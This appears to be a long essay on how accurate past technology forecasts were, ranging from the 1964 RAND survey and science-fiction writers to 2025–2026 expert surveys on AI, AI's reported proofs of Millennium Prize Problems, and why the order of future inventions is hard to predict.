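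Nobody seems to have scored the whole survey, but the panels' ordering of events is easy to check. The space panel expected a permanent ten-person Moon base and a crewed Mars landing before small probes left the solar system. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, has reached interstellar space, but nobody has been to Mars or lived on the Moon. The science panel expected automatic language translation before transplanted or artificial organs. Surgeons transplanted a human heart three years after the survey, while good automatic translation took about half a century.

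The panels' agreement was also less solid than it looked. For drugs that change personality, the median predicted date moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 in successive rounds, all within months. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and the panel's membership had changed, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from better reasoning. In a later RAND report, *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman judged the technique unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

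### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a small company, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future. He chose these three, who were not professional forecasters, because they were famous for their stories and not for being right. He describes the exercise in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

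Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and left out their fiction. It classed each prediction as right, wrong, or ambiguous, with near misses counted as ambiguous. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages exclude the ambiguous predictions, while the last column counts them as not right.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, by Karnofsky's method | Right, as a share of all |
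|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly hover a foot or two above the road. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it went beyond what people already expected. Among the most difficult predictions with a clear result, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17.

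Karnofsky concludes that the three did "fine" overall. Asimov's predictions were detailed and far from obvious, so getting nearly half of them right is much better than guessing. Karnofsky thinks today's forecasts about AI deserve more trust, because forecasters now spend far longer on them and state probabilities. He argues that they would be worth taking seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's.

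The programmer Dan Luu is much harsher. He scored well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and none who had made enough concrete predictions to judge scored above 10%. Michio Kaku got 3%, and Ray Kurzweil got 7% on a set of predictions that his admirers score at 86%. Luu thinks they failed because they applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. He also accuses Karnofsky of overstating forecasters' accuracy by setting aside near misses and accepting predictions too vague to be wrong, such as that something "may well" happen. Even on Luu's account, the three novelists did better than the futurists he scored.

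Some of the dispute is about arithmetic. Volunteers rated 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, and 52% of their ratings were "false". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only three predictions came out closest to "true". But averaging pulls scores towards the middle when raters disagree, and by the same method only 32 predictions, or 30%, came out as "false". Three in 105 is therefore too low an estimate of how many came true, though Kurzweil's record for 2019 is poor by either method. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, attributes the disagreement partly to different ideas of how to judge a track record.

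Luu found better forecasts among people who knew their subject deeply, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, but he chose these examples from memory, which he admits could bias the result. By contrast, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared American predictions with what happened, found that expertise in the particular subject didn't help and that general technical expertise helped only slightly at best. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true.

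### Why scoring is hard

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for lessons in old forecasts and concluded that there was little to learn from them, mainly because so few can be tested fairly. Muehlhauser did not conclude that futurists had done either well or badly.

Many past forecasts are too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast, apparently from the RAND survey, put "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without defining how accurate they had to be. Even precise forecasts need a margin of error. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was close on the total but overestimated the rise by about a quarter. Many forecasts also set no deadline. Arb generally gave undated predictions the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones, so some of its verdicts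 depend on a deadline the author never set.

Scorers also disagree about the same predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score Asimov's predictions in one newspaper article. Ten of them matched predictions Arb had scored, and the model gave the same score as Arb on only seven of those.

Few forecasters gave probabilities, and a single probability is almost impossible to check. RAND's panel put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10%. No such war happened, but that would have been the more likely outcome even if the true chance had been 40%. Researchers need many such forecasts to see whether events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time. To tell a good forecast from an easy one, they also need a baseline, such as what ordinary educated people expected at the time, and hardly any old studies include one.

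The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on precisely worded questions, though the questions were about politics, not technology. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, he and his colleagues examine forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. If technology forecasting is similar, expertise may help predict some inventions but not others.

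Checking a complete list of predictions avoids the bias of remembering only those that came true, but it doesn't account for what the forecasters missed. For example, someone who made ten correct predictions about 2020 but didn't mention the internet would score 100%.

### What counts as coming true

The two studies whose results differ most also used very different rules to judge forecasts. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods or covered shorter periods. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either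 side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would fail if the event came before 2004 or after 2016.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) used an easier test. Ten senior US Army scientists judged 81 forecasts about 2020, taken from five works written mostly in the 1990s, including a novel. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built a system that passed its tests, put one on sale, or begun using one, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts earned partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

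Kott and Perconti counted an invention even if it arrived ten years early, and they did not require wide use, so their test is closer to whether a working prototype exists than to whether a technology is practical. They also dropped the forecasters' caveats and the vaguest statements. Their list includes opposite predictions about electromagnetic guns by different authors. For claims that something will be in everyday use by a given year, the lower figures are the better guide.

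### Why computing was easier to predict

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with 50% or less in each of the other fields, which included health, aerospace, materials and transport. Kott and Perconti found a smaller gap in the same direction. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87 for accuracy, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

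Albright's explanation is that computing had steady trends that were already visible in 1967. Chips kept getting better and cheaper, and each improvement brought in new customers, whose money and experience helped to produce the next one. A trend in performance was not enough without customers. The standard measure of a fusion plasma, which combines its density, temperature and ability to hold heat, improved several thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, not far behind the pace of computer chips. But nobody could sell a reactor that did not yet work, so governments had to fund every step.

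AI researchers could make progress in energy and medicine as predictable as progress in computing if they turned those fields into a series of cheap, frequent improvements that people would buy. Robots and batteries might develop this way, but a space elevator could not, because nobody would pay for part of a cable. Forecasters in the 1960s were much better at predicting computers than machine intelligence. RAND, for example, expected machine translation too early.

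AI could even make computing harder to predict. Extrapolation worked because progress was steady, and a technology explosion would break sharply from the trend. Suppose AI compresses a century of progress into a decade. If accuracy depends on the amount of progress between the forecast and the event, rather than the number of years, a ten-year forecast made at the start of that decade would be as hard as a 100-year forecast is now. Fye and colleagues excluded horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so their accuracy rates don't cover that case. If experiments and institutions still limit the pace, ordinary ten-year accuracy is the right comparison. Past accuracy rates therefore can't show which view of AI is right, because how well they apply depends on how much AI speeds up progress. The gap in accuracy between fields is more likely to last, at least while engineers still have to build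 and test physical things at roughly today's speed.

### Too early, too late and too expensive

Fusion power is the best-known example of excessive optimism. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Three years later British scientists announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion, but they withdrew the claim within months. In 1960 Clarke imagined factories running on cheap fusion power, perhaps before the end of the century. RAND's science panel expected controlled fusion sometime between 1983 and 2000.

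Some later forecasts for fusion power depended on funding. A 1976 American government plan set out five levels of funding, the highest leading to a demonstration plant around 1990 and the lowest never leading to one. In 1980 Congress made a demonstration plant by about 2000 a national goal, but then didn't provide the money. Failed forecasts of this kind reflect budgets as much as physics. They are a good reason to distrust the early-2030s dates that fusion companies now give, but they give little reason to think that fusion power will never work.

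Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made the opposite mistake. In September 1933 he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good evidence for this from an experiment the year before, in which two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, dozens of times the proton's energy, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, so the beam used roughly three million times as much energy as the reactions released.

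Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, the reaction could spread without a beam. He didn't know of a nucleus that behaved like this, but in December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. The first reactor ran in Chicago four years later. Rutherford had correctly judged the only method he knew, but he assumed there would be no other.

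Fission mainly needed a discovery, while fusion needed decades of construction. If AI speeds up discovery much more than construction, sceptics will probably be wrong more often, as Rutherford was about fission, and optimists will keep underestimating how long construction takes, as fusion forecasters did. Cautious forecasts have not been safer, since Wise found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. According to the Big Issue, Asimov published a story in which nobody would ever climb Everest, but two people had already climbed it seven months earlier.

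A forecast can also be right that a technology will work but wrong about the demand for it. AT&T, then America's telephone monopoly, showed its Picturephone at the 1964 New York World's Fair, the fair that prompted Asimov's predictions about 2014. The device worked, and in 1970 AT&T began selling the service in Pittsburgh for $160 a month, well over $1,000 in today's money. The company expected a million sets by 1980 but attracted only a few hundred subscribers, who had hardly anyone to call. *Futurism's Track Record* also distinguishes between what engineers have successfully prototyped and what makes commercial sense. Video calls became common only once people owned a phone or computer with a camera and an internet connection, so that each call cost almost nothing. Arb counted Asimov's prediction of telephones with screens as correct for 2014, though under Kott and Perconti's rule it would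 have been correct in 1970.

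## What forecasters expect now, and why the order is hard to predict

The largest recent forecasting surveys mainly cover AI itself and its effects on medicine and the economy. In autumn 2026, AI solved mathematical problems that most forecasters had expected to stay open until the 2030s or later. It is harder to predict when technologies that people have to build and test will arrive, and harder still to predict their order.

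### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists and people who work in industry or policy. About 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions, as do members of the public.

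LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives answers collected in August and September 2025 from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held in April and May 2026. The table shows each group's median answer.

| Question | Asked in | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
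| Chance, by 2030, that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems | 2025 | 20% | 20% | similar |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 2025 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year when AI will do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The groups disagree most about later years. All three gave similar forecasts of drug sales for 2027 and 2030, and experts expected shares of only 1.6% and 5%. For 2040, the superforecasters' figure is three times the public's.

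In the 2026 round, experts also predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

In the same round, LEAP asked whether more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as an AI system on sale that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert put the chance at 80% and, if it happens, gave even odds that it will happen by 2050. Together these answers imply a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s. If a century of progress in a decade could begin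 only with AGI of this kind, most of the resulting inventions would arrive after 2060. But AI could match human researchers well before it outperformed professionals in every office job, and the panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

### How the wording changes the answer

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. But in the 2023 survey, the median answer for when machines would be able to take over every occupation was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though the two questions describe almost the same achievement.

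*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out another problem. LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would describe AI progress up to 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but thought a quarter of the panel would call it rapid, would have answered 25% for rapid. The headline figure, a 23% chance of rapid progress, is therefore partly a forecast of how much the panel will disagree.

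### What forecasters expected of AI in mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The experts on LEAP's panel put the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another at 10% by 2027 and 60% by 2040. The forecasting site Metaculus asked, in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), when an AI "operating independently" would solve one and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 the median answer from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year.

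On 8 September OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, coordinated by mathematicians who contributed no specialist knowledge, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, followed ten weeks later.

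The rules of these questions explain part of the miss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that a problem counts as solved in LEAP's question only when the Clay Institute says so. Clay requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030, twice the experts' figure. A proof from autumn 2026 can't count before late 2028, so the experts' low figure for 2027 may be right under the rules even though AI did the mathematics far sooner than they expected.

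That excuse doesn't apply to the forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 only days before the proof, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 a month earlier. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July, although some forecasters on the site rarely update their numbers. Claude's own estimate of the chance of a proof within a 40-day window was 0.05%.

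A lack of general forecasting skill doesn't seem to be the reason. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well on other subjects have repeatedly underestimated it. On ordinary questions, AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin too small to distinguish from chance.

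After the Riemann proof, by contrast, some forecasts rose sharply. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the price on a real-money market implied more than a 50% chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028, up from 5% a week earlier. He thinks the rise was an overreaction but that 5% was too low.

### Whether the same error applies to physical technologies

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If their longer forecasts are off by the same factor, the cures Amodei promised in less than a decade could take up to three decades. However, a pattern found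 in six-month forecasts may not hold for ten-year ones.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, erred in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress on publicly measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. The gap is much wider for work inside companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) takes the length of task that benchmark trends suggest AI can handle and compares it with what OpenAI and Google found in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

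The forecasters' reasons are a better guide than the size of their errors. Many of LEAP's sceptics about mathematics wrote that the Millennium Problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that existing kinds of AI could not produce. Others relied on the historical record of one solution in 25 years. The events of autumn 2026 count heavily against both arguments, and they also weaken similar arguments that a new alloy or drug target will take decades.

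Sceptics about AI-discovered drugs mostly pointed instead to slow trials and approval, and to the ordinary Phase II record of early AI drugs. A proof in Lean has no bearing on either. Mayland's forecast for driverless taxis rests on the same distinction, since he thinks AI's capabilities grow faster than they can be put to use. He expected driverless taxis to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%, because he gave more weight to regulations that differ from city to city.

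Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes the best case for applying the lesson beyond mathematics. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Engineers can test a cable by pulling it until it breaks, but they have to make the cable first, and each attempt takes time and material. On this argument, AI should improve fastest at physical problems with tests that take little of either. Altman told interviewers that start-ups working on difficult scientific problems seem optimistic about using the same techniques in most sciences.

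### Why a goal with several unsolved steps is hard to date

Suppose a technology needs five advances, and each is 70% likely within 20 years if researchers work on all five at once. If the advances are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If either all five happen or none do, perhaps because they depend on the same new material, the chance is 70%. Two forecasters who agree on the probability of each advance could therefore differ fourfold on the probability of the technology.

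Now suppose AI raises each step's chance of success to 95%. The five independent steps then have a 77% chance of all succeeding. A forecaster who thinks AI is as likely as not to have this effect would say 47%, the average of 17% and 77%. That is the correct forecast, even though the technology will probably arrive within 20 years if AI has this effect and probably won't if it doesn't. A survey median near 50% may hide the same split.

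The chances fall much further if researchers can start each step only after solving the one before. The last row of the table shows this case, assuming that a step's chance of success stays the same in every year they work on it.

| How the five steps are related | Each step 70% likely in 20 years | Each step 95% likely in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stand or fall together | 70% | 95% |
| Independent, worked on at once | 17% | 77% |
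| Independent, one after another | under 1% | 18% |

When the steps come one after another, even someone sure that AI would help could give only a wide range of dates. The time until the fifth success has an 80% chance of falling between 16 and 53 years in the faster case, and between 40 and 133 years in the slower case.

The surprise in mathematics is mainly a reason to raise the odds for steps that consist of thinking. If two of the five independent steps are thinking steps and their odds rise to 95%, while the other three stay at 70%, the chance of completing all five within 20 years rises from 17% to 31%. With four thinking steps, it rises to 57%. A molecular factory might be closer to the second case, because so much of the work is finding reactions and designing parts, while a fusion plant seems closer to the first.

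### Why the order is harder to predict than the trend

Altman thinks the future has become much harder to predict. In 凤凰网's transcript, he says people in 2000 could predict 2020 quite accurately and people in 2020 could roughly foresee 2025, but he can't make a confident prediction about 2029. He overstates how predictable 2020 was, given how often 20-year forecasts have failed. He gave a similar warning about inventions such as space elevators and nanobots. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that their order would probably be "very unpredictable" but that "the trend seems certain at this point".

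Forecasters can reasonably be more confident about the trend than about the order. If ten technologies each had an independent 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, the chance that at least three would arrive is about 95%. But a forecaster who named three in advance would have only a 12.5% chance of seeing all three arrive in that time.

The trend is much less certain if the ten technologies depend on a shared condition, such as AI learning to get more from each experiment, because most of them might then arrive together, or hardly any. The limits on AI that Altman himself proposes would be another shared condition. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have a worse record on politics and economics, and that these will increasingly determine what happens.

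One reason the order could change is that some steps stay hidden until researchers solve earlier ones. Biologists learned how badly inflammation would obstruct mRNA medicines only after they began putting mRNA into animals. Hidden steps make forecasts too optimistic as well as uncertain. If a technology seems to need five independent steps, each 70% likely to succeed, but really needs eight, its chance of success falls from 17% to 6%. The least studied technologies probably have the most hidden steps, so a short list of remaining problems can reflect a lack of research.

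A single discovery can also bring several goals closer at once. AlphaFold helped drug designers and reopened Drexler's route to molecular machines. In August, Howlett correctly reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline for the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Nobody forecasting in August could have allowed for an idea that another company would publish eight weeks later.

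Money and effort move towards whatever seems to be working. Investors have put billions into fusion since stronger magnets made smaller machines plausible, while funding for the metformin trial has been hard to find. AI could make these shifts much faster. Training a generation of fusion physicists takes years, but a company can move 10,000 AI agents from one problem to another in a day. A small early success could attract so much effort that the technology overtakes others that had seemed closer to practical use.

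### Forecasts that help more than dates

A conditional forecast gives the chance of an outcome if something else happens first, so it separates the two scenarios that the 47% figure combines. LEAP asked for such forecasts in June and July 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

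These answers are closer to the sceptics' view than to the compressed century. In LEAP's rapid scenario, as worded in 2025, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks by 2030. Even so, the median expert expects life expectancy to rise by only 16 years in the 77 years to 2100, compared with 13 years in the previous 77. The expected rise is about a fifth of the pace needed for longevity escape velocity. Many experts doubted that new treatments would reach everyone, so their life expectancy forecasts partly reflect pessimism about health systems. The experts also expect rich economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 after rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, whereas Binder's industrial explosion would double output roughly every year.

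Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about cause. Alexander's example is an election, but the same problem arises with technology. Suppose forecasters say fusion power will come sooner if governments double their funding. They may think money speeds up the work, or only that governments would pay more once SPARC had succeeded. To separate the two, forecasters have to compare cases in which SPARC did equally well but the funding differed. AI forecasters could easily work through thousands of such combinations, although the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

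Early milestones can show whether AI is speeding up progress long before a technology arrives. In the five-step example, a step that is 70% likely within 20 years has a 26% chance of success in the first five, assuming the same chance every year. If AI has raised the 20-year figure to 95%, the five-year chance is 53%. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% estimate that AI has sped up progress this much. If two steps chosen in advance both succeed within five years, that estimate should rise to about 80%. If neither succeeds, it should fall to about 29%.

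Forecasters have to choose the milestones beforehand, from the hardest part of the work. For a space elevator, a good milestone would be a metre of finished cable that keeps most of graphene's strength. For brain emulation, it would be a model built from a preserved fish brain that predicts activity recorded while the fish was alive. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, to show how quickly AI is improving. These figures will help in judging how much thinking AI can do, but forecasters will need laboratory results to judge how much sooner anything will be built.
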